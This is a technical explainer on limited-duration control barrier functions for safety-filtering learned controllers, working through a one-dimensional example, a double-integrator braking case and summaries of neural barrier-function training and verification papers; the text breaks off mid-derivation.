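# Limited-duration control barrier functions for learned controllers

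## Keeping a system safe forever, and keeping it safe for a set time

A limited-duration control barrier function is a control engineering tool for keeping a machine out of forbidden states for at least a set time. It assigns a number to each state of the machine, and as long as the controller limits how fast that number grows, the machine stays within bounds until the time is up. Ohnishi, Notomista and colleagues proposed it in *Constraint Learning for Control Tasks with Limited Duration Barrier Functions* (2019) as a relaxation of the older control barrier function, whose guarantee has no end date. Engineers often pair barrier functions with controllers learned from data. A neural network that steers a robot may pass every test and still do something dangerous in a state no test covered. A barrier function gives engineers a condition they can check and enforce without understanding the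 network.

### States, controls and the safe set

Control theory describes a machine by its state x, a list of numbers that captures everything about the present that bears on the future. For a car the list might hold position, heading, speed and turning rate. The state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

The left side is the rate of change of the state. The drift term f(x) gives the motion when the control u is zero, and g(x) gives the direction and strength of the control's effect. The control must come from a limited set U, because motors have a maximum torque and brakes have a maximum force. This limit causes much of the difficulty in what follows.

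The safe set O contains the states that the designer allows. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small car on a race track as its running example. The car's state is in O when the car is between the track edges, its speed is between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second and its turning rate is within bounds. The car can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared.

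A system can be in the safe set O now and still be unable to stay there. A car five centimetres from the track edge, heading straight at it at top speed, is still in O, but no permitted control will keep it there, because braking from 1.5 to 0.1 metres per second takes 1.12 metres. Wang and colleagues computed the largest set of states from which some control keeps the car on the track forever. At higher speeds, that set lies further from the track edges.

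A set is *forward invariant* under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it for all later time. A set is *control-invariant* if, from each of its states, some permitted control can keep the system in the set forever. Control invariance depends only on the machine and the limits of its actuators, whereas forward invariance also depends on the controller. To keep a system safe forever, an engineer looks for a control-invariant set inside O and a controller that makes it forward invariant. The papers use some of these words differently. Wang and colleagues call O the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for the part of O in which a controller can keep the system.

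### A system with a single number

One very small system shows nearly all of this, and its answers come out exactly:

dx/dt = x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.5, safe while |x| < 1

The state is a single number. Without control, it moves away from zero, and it moves faster the further it is from zero, much as a broomstick balanced on a palm falls faster the more it leans. The control can push back with a strength of at most 0.5.

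Suppose x is positive. The strongest push towards zero is u = −0.5, which gives dx/dt = x − 0.5. This rate is negative below 0.5, so the state moves back towards zero. At 0.5 the push and the drift cancel. Above 0.5 the rate is positive whatever the control does, so the state moves outwards, where the drift is stronger. The negative side is symmetric. A controller can therefore keep the system safe forever only if it starts with |x| ≤ 0.5. The remaining states make up half of the safe set, and the system will eventually leave the safe set from any of them.

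A *policy* is a rule that assigns a control to each state. One policy that keeps the largest possible set of states safe forever here is u = −2x, cut off at ±0.5. Near zero it turns the dynamics into dx/dt = −x, which returns the state to zero, and farther out it applies the maximum control toward zero. Under the policy u = 0, only x = 0 stays safe forever. An invariant set found for one policy can therefore be much smaller than the largest one possible for the system.

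### Checking only the edge

Testing invariance from the definition would mean following every trajectory for all time. Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that checking the boundary of the set is enough. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated his paper from German in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*.

In the modern form of the result, a smooth function h describes the set: h is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. As the state moves, h changes at the rate

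dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)

where ∇h, the gradient, collects the slopes of h in each direction. For a system whose controller is already fixed, the set is forward invariant if and only if

dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h(x) = 0

This condition means that at each boundary point, the motion runs along the boundary or back into the set. When the control has not yet been chosen, the set is control-invariant if and only if each boundary state has at least one permitted u that achieves this.

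The theorem requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. To see why, suppose dx/dt = −1 and h(x) = x³, which describes the set x ≥ 0. At x = 0 the slope of h is zero, so dh/dt is zero and the test passes, but the state still leaves the set.

In the one-dimensional system, the function h(x) = 1 − x² describes the whole safe set, including its boundary. At x = 1, the best available control gives dh/dt = −2 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = −1, so the test correctly fails. With h(x) = 0.25 − x², the boundary is at ±0.5, where the best available control gives dh/dt = 0, so the test passes with no margin.

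### The control barrier function

Nagumo's condition places no constraint on the interior of the set. A controller can therefore drive the state toward the edge at full speed and turn it at the last instant, and a controller that waits until the edge to act tends to switch abruptly back and forth there. Earlier work avoided this by requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, which is too strict because the state can then never move closer to the edge.

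Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, settled on a condition in between:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A function h is a *control barrier function* (CBF) if, at every state in its set, some permitted control satisfies this inequality. Far from the edge of the set, h is large, so α(h) is large and h may decrease quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the allowed rate of decrease, and at the edge the inequality becomes Nagumo's.

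The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. Then h can fall at a rate of at most γ times its current value, so h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which gets small but never reaches zero. The larger γ is, the closer the system can get to the boundary of the safe set before the controller has to react.

The relaxation loses no generality, at least for closed and bounded sets. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) give both directions of the result in *Control Barrier Functions*. Any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the inequality throughout the set makes the set forward invariant. Conversely, if some sufficiently smooth controller can keep the state inside the set, then the h that describes the set is a CBF. They also note that if the inequality holds in a region around the set as well, the same controllers drive the state back when noise pushes it outside.

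### A filter around any controller

The control enters dh/dt only through the product with g(x), so at any given state the CBF condition is a linear inequality in u. This is what makes the method quick enough to run on a machine in motion. Let k(x) be the control that some existing controller proposes. A *safety filter* solves, at every instant,

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

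When U has flat sides, this is a quadratic program, because it minimizes the squared distance to a target within a region bounded by flat faces. Solvers handle such problems in real time. If the proposal already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it substitutes the nearest control that does.

The filter works the same way however k(x) is produced, so the control can come from a formula, a person with a joystick or a neural network with millions of weights. The filter does need a model of the dynamics, f and g, and a valid h.

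In the one-dimensional system at x = 0.4, with h(x) = 0.25 − x², a network might output u = 0.3, which would move the state outwards. With γ = 1, the inequality requires u ≤ −0.2875, so the filter reverses the input's direction. With γ = 5, it requires u ≤ 0.1625, so the filter only reduces the input. At x = 0.5, both filters give u = −0.5, and both keep the state within ±0.5 forever.

Suppose an engineer skips the analysis and builds the filter directly from the safe set, with h(x) = 1 − x² and γ = 2. At x = 0.6, the network outputs u = 0.4. This satisfies the inequality, so the filter lets it through, even though no allowed control can keep the system safe from that state. Once x exceeds about 0.84, no control within ±0.5 satisfies the inequality, so the quadratic program has no solution. The filter works correctly, but h is not a CBF because the actuator is too weak to keep the state in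 the safe set.

Actuators are usually weak. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, point out that any α works if inputs are unlimited and the control always influences h directly, but with limited inputs a poor choice of α can stop a candidate function from being a valid CBF. The engineer therefore has to find both a set that the machine can stay inside and an α that works with it. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) shrinks the safe set through a series of intermediate sets until the limited control can keep the system inside what remains. Wang and colleagues note that building a controller from a CBF is straightforward, but finding the CBF is much harder and no universal formula exists.

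### How long the doomed states last

The states between 0.5 and 1 in the small system will all fail, but they do not fail at once. With the strongest push, the distance beyond 0.5 grows in proportion to itself:

x(t) − 0.5 = (x(0) − 0.5)e^t

The state leaves the safe set when the left side reaches 0.5, so the *exit time* is ln(0.5/(x(0) − 0.5)). From x(0) = 0.8, this is ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51 seconds. No policy keeps the state safe for longer, because any weaker push lets it move outwards faster at every point. With no push, the exit time is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 seconds.

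Turning the formula round gives the states that some control can keep safe for a time T:

|x| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5e^(−T)

| T (seconds) | States that some control can keep safe for T |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | x within ±0.803 |
| 1 | x within ±0.684 |
| 2 | x within ±0.568 |
| 3 | x within ±0.525 |
| forever | x within ±0.5 |

The finite horizon adds a strip beyond 0.5. The strip shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each further second of T, and most of it is gone by T = 3.

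This calculation is a special case of a general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. For every state and every horizon t, the method computes a margin, which is the smallest distance to the forbidden region over the next t seconds under the control that keeps that distance as large as possible. Some control can keep the system safe for t seconds exactly when the margin at its starting state is zero or more. For the small system, with 1 − |x| as the distance, the margin when |x| > 0.5 is 0.5 − (|x| − 0.5)e^t, which reaches zero at the limit given by the formula above. For larger systems, a computer has to solve for the margin on a grid of states. Wang and colleagues recommend the grid method for systems with few state variables and known equations, and learned approximations for systems with many state variables.

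### Putting a number on the future

The learned approximations that later became limited-duration barriers come from reinforcement learning, where a program improves a policy by trial and error. Its central object is the *value function*. Fix a policy and a running cost ℓ(x), the penalty per second for being in state x. The value of a state is the total cost that the policy will run up from there, with later costs counted for less:

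V(x) = ∫ e^(−βt) ℓ(x(t)) dt, from t = 0 onwards

The constant β is the *discount rate*. A cost incurred t seconds ahead is multiplied by e^(−βt), so with β = 1 a cost three seconds ahead has about a twentieth of its full weight. Discounting also keeps the total cost finite. Without it, as Ohnishi and colleagues observe, the total is finite only if the policy brings the system to rest at a state with zero cost, and many useful policies never do that.

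A value function can encode exit times. Let the cost be zero until the state leaves the safe set and one per second from then on. Then V(x) = e^(−βT_e)/β, where T_e is the exit time from x under the policy. In the small system with full push and β = 1, the value is 0.6 at x = 0.8 and 0.2 at x = 0.6. It is zero at every state from which the policy stays in the safe set forever.

A control barrier function h is high where the system is safe, and the controller must keep it from falling too fast. Ohnishi and colleagues' limited-duration function, B, uses the opposite sign convention. They build it from value functions, which are low where the system is safe because they penalize danger, so the controller must keep B from growing too fast.

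### Limited-duration safety

A policy that satisfies the constraints forever is not always available, so Ohnishi and colleagues define safety for a set time. A system has *limited-duration safety* for a time T > 0 if there is a starting set C_T inside O, and a policy, such that under that policy every trajectory starting in C_T stays in O for all times 0 ≤ t < T. The definition places no condition on what happens from T onwards.

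In the small system, the largest possible starting set for T = 1 reaches to 0.684 instead of 0.5, which makes it 37 percent wider. Some other systems can be kept safe for a limited time but not forever. If the drift changes so that dx/dt = 1 + u, with the same limit on u and the same safe set, the state always moves right at 0.5 per second or faster, so O contains no control-invariant set. The system can still be kept safe for one second from any starting point in O up to x = 0.5.

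A limited-duration guarantee ends after time T, and it may not renew as the system runs. Under forward invariance, a state in the set stays in the set, so the same guarantee holds at every later time. Under limited-duration safety, the guaranteed time can shrink even with the best control. For example, the original system starting at x = 0.684 has one second of guaranteed safety. After a tenth of a second under the best control, the state is at 0.703, outside C_1, and only 0.9 seconds of guaranteed safety remain.

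A guarantee of safety for T seconds is enough if, within that time, the task ends or the machine reaches a place where it can recover. If neither happens, the guarantee only ensures that any failure comes after T seconds. The limited-duration barrier function therefore raises the question of what an engineer gains by settling for T seconds, and what it takes for that time to be enough.

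## Why a learned barrier function seldom proves safety forever

To prove safety forever, a barrier function must satisfy the barrier inequality at every state of the set, and a function fitted to data usually violates it somewhere. An engineer who accepts a safety guarantee of only T seconds is therefore giving up a permanent guarantee that a learned function rarely provides.

### Braking too late

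Stopping before a wall is one of the simplest safety problems, and even there a sensible-looking barrier function designed by hand can fail. Let p be a vehicle's distance from the wall in metres and v its velocity, which is negative when the vehicle approaches. The control u is the acceleration, at most 1 metre per second squared in either direction:

dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, with |u| ≤ 1, safe while p ≥ 0

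This system is the double integrator. A safety filter cannot use the obvious barrier function, h = p, because its derivative, dh/dt = v, does not contain the control u. The usual remedy is to limit the approach speed in proportion to the distance, v ≥ −κp, which gives the barrier function h = v + κp. Its derivative, dh/dt = u + κv, contains u. Engineers call functions built this way higher-order control barrier functions.

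With κ = 1, the rule allows a speed of 8 metres per second at a distance of 8 metres. Under full braking from there, the distance after t seconds is 8 − 8t + t²/2, so the vehicle hits the wall after 1.07 seconds at 6.9 metres per second. Stopping from speed |v| takes v²/2 metres, so the vehicle can stop in time only if v ≥ −√(2p), which limits its speed at 8 metres to 4 metres per second.

The rule fails Nagumo's test wherever p is greater than 1/κ², because full braking on the boundary v = −κp gives dh/dt = 1 − κ²p, which is negative there. Serlin and colleagues (2023) therefore conclude in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* that κ = 0 is the only valid choice, and κ = 0 forbids any movement towards the wall. Their conclusion assumes that p can be arbitrarily large. On a track 100 metres long, κ = 0.1 passes the test for this wall, but one metre from the wall it limits the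 vehicle to 0.1 metres per second, where the true limit is 1.4 metres per second.

A safety filter built on the faulty rule gives no early warning. Suppose the vehicle starts at rest 20 metres from the wall, where it could stay safe forever, the proposed control is always full acceleration towards the wall, and κ and γ are both 1. The filter then requires u ≥ −2v − p. It first overrides the proposal after 4.48 seconds, when the vehicle is 9.96 metres from the wall and needs 10.04 metres to stop. h is then still 5.48, far above zero. About half a second later, no permitted acceleration satisfies the inequality, and full braking from that point ends in a collision at 1.9 metres per second.

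A line of algebra gives the true limit for the double integrator, but most machines have no such formula. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is impractical for systems with more than five state variables, according to So and colleagues. They also note that many papers proposing barrier functions ignore actuator limits.

### What training checks

A neural network can represent much more complicated boundaries than v + κp, so researchers have tried to learn h instead of designing it. The usual recipe, as So and colleagues describe it, draws sample states and adjusts the network to reduce two penalties:

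max(0, m + h(x)) at each sampled forbidden state

max(0, −dh/dt − γh(x)) at each sampled state

The first penalty is zero when h ≤ −m, for a small positive margin m, so that forbidden states fall outside the set h ≥ 0. The second is zero when the CBF inequality holds under the training policy. If both were zero at every state, not only at the samples, h would satisfy the conditions for a control barrier function.

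Both penalties can be zero while the set h ≥ 0 is empty, as So and colleagues point out, which makes the function useless. For example, let dx/dt = −x, so that every state drifts towards zero, and let the forbidden states be those with |x| ≥ 1. The whole safe set is forward invariant. Now take h(x) = −x² − 0.0001 with γ = 1. Then dh/dt = 2x², so dh/dt + h = x² − 0.0001, and the inequality fails only within 0.01 of zero. If no sample falls in that interval, both penalties are zero even though h is negative everywhere. Replacing 0.0001 with a smaller constant makes the interval narrower, so drawing more samples does not remove the problem.

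Many researchers therefore add a penalty that pushes h above zero on a region they believe to be safe:

max(0, −h(x)) at each sampled state of that region

This requires knowing the region in advance. Some earlier work used the set of initial states, and some assumed that the region was available without explaining how to find it. Other work ran the policy from each state for a fixed number of steps and labeled the state safe if nothing went wrong. In the one-dimensional system of the previous section, a one-second run with the strongest push would label every state out to 0.684 as safe, including those beyond 0.5, which will eventually become unsafe whatever the controller does. Training would treat all these states as safe forever, even though the run only showed that they stay safe for one second.

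If the guessed region is too large, no function can bring all three penalties to zero. In the experiments of So and colleagues, the network then learned a set larger than the true control-invariant set and violated the inequality. If the region is too small, the result can be valid but overly conservative. Reachability analysis would supply the right region, but its solution is already a barrier function, so training a network would be unnecessary.

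Other researchers have tried rewarding the network for a larger set instead of guessing a region, but So and colleagues object that the added term is nonzero even for the best valid function, so its weight trades the size of the set against the correctness of the inequality. Their own method learns the worst future cost of a policy and needs no guessed region, but they stress that the learned function supports no claim of safety until someone verifies it.

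### From a small error to a failure time

Suppose that the training goes well and the inequality almost holds. The *residual* at a state is the amount by which a learned function fails to satisfy the equation or inequality it should satisfy there. Let ε be the largest residual anywhere in the set h ≥ 0, so that

dh/dt ≥ −γh − ε

Errors in the model of the dynamics have the same effect, because they too shift dh/dt from its computed value. An elementary calculation, which is not a published result, shows how long the state is certain to remain in the set. Adding ε/γ to h gives a quantity that falls at a rate of at most γ times its own value. If h starts at h₀, then

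h(t) ≥ (h₀ + ε/γ)e^(−γt) − ε/γ

The right side stays positive until

t = (1/γ) ln(1 + γh₀/ε)

With γ = 1, h₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, this time is 2.4 seconds. Reducing the error tenfold, to 0.005, extends it only to 4.6 seconds. Each further tenfold reduction adds 2.3 seconds, because the time depends on the logarithm of the error. A ten-second guarantee would need an error of about 0.00002, and a one-minute guarantee would need one far smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

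A smaller γ lengthens the guaranteed time. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it rises from 2.4 to 6.9 seconds, and a one-minute guarantee needs an error of about 0.0001, which is at least conceivable. But a smaller γ also makes the inequality stricter, and the permitted controls may be unable to satisfy it.

The formula gives a worst case, in which the residual is always at its maximum and always pushes the state outwards. A real trajectory may stay in the safe set much longer, or never leave it. But the residual of a learned function is fixed at each state, so it does not average out over time as random noise might. If the proposed control keeps pushing a machine against its limit, the filter holds the machine near the same few states, where the same error acts on it at every instant.

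### Absorbing the error with spare margin

A finite horizon is not the only way to deal with a persistent error. Suppose that the relaxed inequality holds beyond the edge of the set as well, out to the states where h = −ε/γ. At those states the right side, −γh − ε, is exactly zero, so h cannot fall any further. By Nagumo's theorem, the larger set

h ≥ −ε/γ

is forward invariant. The state may cross the line h = 0, but it goes no further than −ε/γ. If the whole of the larger set lies inside the safe set, the machine is safe forever despite the error. Control theorists call this property *input-to-state safety*: a bounded error enlarges the invariant set by a bounded amount.

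The one-dimensional system dx/dt = x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.5, shows how the margin shrinks the guaranteed set. With h = 0.25 − x², the set reaches ±0.5, the largest that any controller can hold. For ε = 0.05 and γ = 1, the enlarged set would reach ±0.548, where the state moves outwards even under the strongest inward push. The inequality cannot hold there, so the argument fails. With h = 0.16 − x², the enlarged set reaches only ±0.458, where the strongest push still moves the state inwards. A controller that keeps the residual below 0.05 throughout this set will hold the state in it forever, but the guarantee does not cover states with |x| between 0.458 and 0.5.

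For this system, that is clearly a better trade-off than a guarantee of 2.4 seconds. It is possible because a control-invariant set exists and the designer left some of it unused. Training that rewards the largest possible set tends to use up this margin. A system with no control-invariant set, such as the drifting dx/dt = 1 + u, can only have a finite-horizon guarantee.

Both calculations depend on ε being a true upper bound on the residual, which has to be proved for unsampled states as well as sampled ones. A low average residual over the samples is not enough, because a single state between samples can have a much larger residual. Input-to-state safety also needs the bound to hold outside the original set, where training data may be sparse.

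### Proving the inequality between the samples

Verification computes bounds that hold over whole regions of states. This takes a lot of computation for a network with many neurons, and for years researchers mostly used general-purpose solvers that search for a state violating the condition. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replaced the solver with a faster, more approximate method. They divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each simplex, they bound the network's output, its gradient and the dynamics above and below with linear functions, then combine these into lower and upper bounds on dh/dt + γh. If the lower bound is non-negative, the inequality holds throughout the simplex. If the upper bound shows a violation at a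 state where h ≥ 0, the network is not a CBF. If neither bound is conclusive, the program splits the simplex in two along its longest edge and tries again.

The researchers tested six systems with two to four state variables, and all six networks passed. On two of them, the method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal, an established solver, took 635 and 1,820. On two others, including one whose network had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, dReal timed out and the new method finished in 25 and 145 seconds. The slowest of the six runs took 36 minutes and examined about three million regions, even though its network had only two layers of 64 neurons. All the runs were on an old desktop computer, so better hardware would shorten the times. Only two of the six systems have a control input. The other four have fixed dynamics, and the proof for them covers only forward invariance.

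Most of the verification work falls in regions where h or dh/dt + γh is close to zero. This makes the largest possible set hard to verify. In the one-dimensional system, the inequality holds with no margin at the edges of the set, ±0.5, so a lower bound with any slack is negative there, however small the simplices are.

A network that fails such a test as a whole may still be correct on part of its set. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) presents a method for finding that part when the system moves in discrete time steps under a fixed controller. The method first finds a region in which the barrier condition holds, then traces a connected piece of the network's set and checks that the piece lies inside the region. Because the state jumps from one step to the next, the method also has to rule out a jump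 into a different piece of the set, where the proof may not apply.

For an inverted pendulum with two state variables, the two stages took 1.2 and 8.3 seconds on a laptop. For a bicycle model with three, they took 9.5 and 8.8 seconds. The barrier networks were tiny, with single hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. With two state variables, doubling the number of neurons from 32 to 64 roughly quadrupled the median time of the tracing stage. The time grew exponentially with the number of state variables.

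The pendulum and bicycle proofs also have a gap that more computing time cannot close. Vaisi and colleagues trained a second network on 2,000 samples to imitate the equations of motion, and the certificate applies to that network. The real pendulum's motion differs from the network's prediction by some amount at each state. This difference is again a residual, so the certificate holds for the real machine only if someone bounds the difference and the set has enough margin to absorb it.

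*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) makes the proof part of the training. Its penalties resemble the ones above, but each uses the worst value that the function could take over an entire region of states. The program encloses all the states where the function is zero in small regions, and it penalises any region in which the motion might not point strictly inwards. When the total penalty reaches zero, the function is a proven barrier. Its safe set cannot be empty, because it must contain a given set of initial states.

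This method succeeded in all ten training runs on each of 13 systems with two to nine state variables, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. On a linear system with eight state variables, it took 1.0 second, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training a network and searching for counterexamples, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80 percent of its runs. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, although the paper calls it "consistently slower". On one of those four, which has two state variables and exponential terms in its dynamics, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and this method took 19.

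The perfect success rate also depended on choosing a suitable network for each system. In separate tests, the simplest network never produced a certificate for the exponential system within 10,000 rounds of training. The deepest network did so in up to 90 percent of runs, depending on how finely the program divided the regions. On a linear system with four state variables, however, the deepest network succeeded in at most half of runs. Complicated dynamics caused more trouble than having many state variables. None of the 13 systems has a control input, so the method as tested proves that a finished system is safe but does not supply a filter for a new controller.

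All these methods need equations of motion, or a network that stands in for them. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) instead uses recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, a control and the next state. It also assumes a known bound on how fast the next state can change as the current state or control changes. The sampled states become the corners of a mesh of triangles, and the barrier function is linear on each triangle. At each corner, the method enforces the barrier inequality with an extra safety term, equal to the steepest slope of the function times the bound on the dynamics times the size of the triangle. This term is large enough to cover every state between the corners, so the guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic. Denser sampling makes the term smaller, and the method can add samples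 only where it needs them.

The same term restricts which sets the method can find. Every state on the boundary has to move strictly inwards at the next step, since a boundary state that lands on the boundary again violates the inequality. The method therefore cannot find the set ±0.5 in the one-dimensional system either. In tests with two state variables, it found a larger set than a standard model-based calculation did for a nonlinear system without control, and nearly the largest possible set for a linear system with control. When the data are too sparse, the method may return an empty set, which is correct but useless. Building the mesh with standard methods becomes difficult beyond about six dimensions, although Strong and colleagues cite recent techniques that reach 17.

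As of 2026, researchers can prove that a learned barrier function keeps a system safe forever, but mostly for small systems and often for systems whose controller is already fixed. The simulated fighter jet on which So and colleagues tested their filter has 16 state variables, and they give no such proof for its barrier function.

A failed verification can still prove safety for a limited time. Vertovec and colleagues compute a lower bound on dh/dt + γh over each simplex, and if the lowest of these over the whole set is −0.005, then 0.005 is a proven value for ε. With γ = 1 and h₀ = 0.5, the formula above gives 4.6 seconds of guaranteed safety, provided that the set h ≥ 0 lies inside the safe set. An engineer who needs only 2.4 seconds can stop dividing the simplices as soon as every lower bound is above −0.05. This should save the most effort near the edge of the set, where the proof of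 endless safety needs the finest mesh. A limited-duration barrier function includes the finite time in its condition from the start, so the engineer does not have to derive it from a failed proof.

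## The limited-duration barrier function, worked through on a one-dimensional system

Ohnishi and colleagues wanted to reuse what a machine has learned. A program that has learned to balance a pole on a cart should not have to start from nothing when it next has to move the cart sideways with the pole upright, because both tasks forbid the same states. A control barrier function could store this shared knowledge, but it needs a control-invariant set, which is hard to find unless one assumes that the system is stable. They therefore used a weaker requirement, calling a policy "good enough" for a task if it gives limited-duration safety for a time T, every run of the task starts in the starting set C_T, and the machine can finish the task within T. *Automatica* published the final version of their paper in 2021.

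### The definition

Let B be a function that gives each state a number of zero or more and has a continuous gradient. Two positive constants, L and β, and the horizon T define two sets:

safe set O: B(x) < L/β

starting set C_T: B(x) ≤ (L/β)e^(−βT)

The level for C_T is lower, so C_T lies inside O and shrinks as T grows. B is a *limited-duration control barrier function* (LDCBF) for O and T if C_T is not empty and, at every state in O, some permitted control achieves

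dB/dt ≤ α((L/β)e^(−βT) − B) + βB

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Outside C_T its argument is negative, so α is at most zero and B can grow at a rate of at most βB. Inside C_T the argument is positive, and α lets B grow faster than that.

The two levels make sense if B is a value function that encodes exit times. With a cost of L per second after exit, a state with exit time T_e has the value (L/β)e^(−βT_e). The value is therefore L/β at exit and (L/β)e^(−βT) at T seconds before exit, so C_T contains exactly the states that the policy keeps safe for at least T. As the system approaches exit under this policy, B grows at the rate βB. Outside C_T, the LDCBF inequality with α = 0 lets any controller, not just the original policy, increase B at up to this rate.

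The control enters dB/dt linearly, as it did with h, so a quadratic program can adjust any proposed control to satisfy the inequality. T is a fixed number in the inequality, so the filter doesn't track elapsed time and applies the same rule throughout a run, unlike filters whose barrier depends on time.

### Why the system stays safe until T

Take a trajectory that starts in C_T and at some point leaves O. Before leaving, it must cross the edge of C_T for the last time. Call that moment T_p. At T_p, B equals (L/β)e^(−βT). From then until the exit, the state is outside C_T, so α is zero or negative and dB/dt ≤ βB. A quantity that grows at a rate of at most β times its own value gains at most a factor of e^(βt) in t seconds. Therefore

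B(x(t)) ≤ (L/β)e^(−βT) · e^(β(t − T_p))

The right side reaches L/β, the edge of the safe set, at t = T_p + T. The system cannot leave the safe set before then, and because T_p ≥ 0, it stays safe for at least T.

The T seconds are counted from the last moment the state is in C_T, so a controller that keeps bringing the state back to C_T keeps the system safe for longer, although the inequality does not require this. The proof uses the inequality only between the edge of C_T and the edge of O, so any sufficiently smooth controller could be used inside C_T without losing the guarantee. Imposing the inequality inside C_T as well makes the filter tighten gradually instead of all at once at the edge of C_T.

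The result requires the engineer to know the dynamics, as any safety filter does. The controller must be locally Lipschitz, meaning that the control changes at a limited rate from one state to the next, so that each starting state has exactly one trajectory. O must lie strictly inside a bounded region, so that a trajectory can leave O only by raising B to L/β. For the quadratic program, Ohnishi and colleagues also assume that U has flat sides and that the inequality leaves some slack, meaning that the controls that satisfy it do not shrink to a single point. With that slack and a smooth enough B, the program has a unique solution that is Lipschitz in the state.

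The easiest assumption to overlook is that a suitable control exists at every state in O. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) criticises papers on ordinary CBFs that assume this instead of checking it under the real input limits. Those papers' theorems then amount to the claim that a system is safe if some controller keeps it safe. The same criticism would apply to an LDCBF, because the inequality still has to be checked even though a finite horizon makes it easier to satisfy.

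### Checking the inequality on the small system

The system dx/dt = x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.5 and the safe set |x| < 1, is small enough to check by hand. The calculations for it in this section are illustrations and do not come from Ohnishi and colleagues. Take

B(x) = max(0, 2|x| − 1)², with L = β = 2

Then L/β = 1, and B is below 1 exactly when |x| is below 1, so O is the intended safe set. For |x| ≤ 0.5, B and its slope are both zero, so every control satisfies the inequality.

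Between 0.5 and 1, the slope of B is 4(2x − 1). Under the strongest push, u = −0.5, the state moves at x − 0.5, which is half of 2x − 1. Multiplying the two gives

dB/dt = 2(2x − 1)² = 2B

This equals βB, so the strongest push satisfies the inequality with equality when the α term is zero. The same argument holds on the negative side by symmetry, so B is an LDCBF for every T.

The starting set contains the states with (2|x| − 1)² ≤ e^(−2T), which means

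|x| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5e^(−T)

These are all the states that some control can keep safe for T. This B leaves none of them out because it is a value function. The exit time under the strongest push is T_e = −ln(2x − 1), so B = (2x − 1)² = e^(−2T_e).

The simpler function max(0, 2|x| − 1), with L = β = 1, gives the same sets, but it has a kink at x = ±0.5, where it has no gradient. Squaring the function removes the kink but doubles its growth rate, so β has to be 2.

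Because B fits this closely, it leaves no margin for error. Outside C_T, where α is zero, only u = −0.5 satisfies the inequality, so the quadratic program lacks the slack that Ohnishi and colleagues assume. The filtered control is still Lipschitz here, as its formula shows further on, but model errors break the guarantee. If the true drift is 1.1x instead of x, applying u = −0.5 from the edge of C_1, at 0.684, keeps the state safe for only 0.79 seconds instead of one second.

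Raising β provides slack but shrinks the starting set. With the same B and L = β = 4, the inequality allows growth of 4B, while the strongest push needs only 2B. The starting set for one second then ends at 0.568, although the strongest push would keep a state there safe for two seconds. Outside this smaller set, the strongest push satisfies the inequality even with the drift of 1.1x. However, the filter has to reserve the slack for model error, because a badly chosen control could otherwise use up the whole allowance of 4B. Ohnishi and colleagues point out a related trade-off, in which a controller that enforces a smaller β than the one that defines C_T keeps the system safe for longer than T.

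### How α decides between a finite and an endless guarantee

If α is zero for all negative arguments, the inequality outside C_T is just dB/dt ≤ βB, and after time T the guarantee ends. Ohnishi and colleagues use such an α to prove that value functions can serve as LDCBFs.

An α that is negative for negative arguments is stricter. Take α(q) = aq with a greater than β, and write c for the level (L/β)e^(−βT) that defines C_T. The inequality becomes

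dB/dt ≤ a(c − B) + βB = (a − β)(B* − B), with B* = ac/(a − β)

When B reaches B*, the right side is zero and B can grow no further. The set B ≤ B* is therefore forward invariant. It contains C_T, and it lies inside O if B* is less than L/β, which works out to

a > β/(1 − e^(−βT))

With an α this steep, any controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the system safe forever. The inequality is the ordinary CBF condition for h = B* − B, with γ = a − β.

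The permitted controls must still be able to satisfy the inequality, and in the small system they cannot. For T = 1 and β = 2, a must exceed 2.31. With a = 3, B* is 0.406, and the set B ≤ B* would reach to |x| = 0.819, where the state moves outwards under every permitted control. The inequality already fails just outside C_1, where the slowest growth in B that any permitted control can achieve is exactly 2B and a negative α requires slower growth. For this B and β, α is usable only if it is zero for negative arguments.

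### A state that could have been safe forever

The LDCBF filter can also let a system lose the ability to stay safe forever. Suppose the small system starts at x = 0, where it still has that ability, and a faulty network outputs u = +0.5 at every instant. The state then follows x(t) = 0.5(e^t − 1) and reaches 0.5 after 0.69 seconds. B is zero and flat up to that point, so the filter leaves the network's output unchanged. Once x is above 0.5, no permitted control can bring it back.

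Beyond 0.5, the inequality limits the control to

u ≤ −0.5 + α(e^(−2T) − B)/(4(2x − 1))

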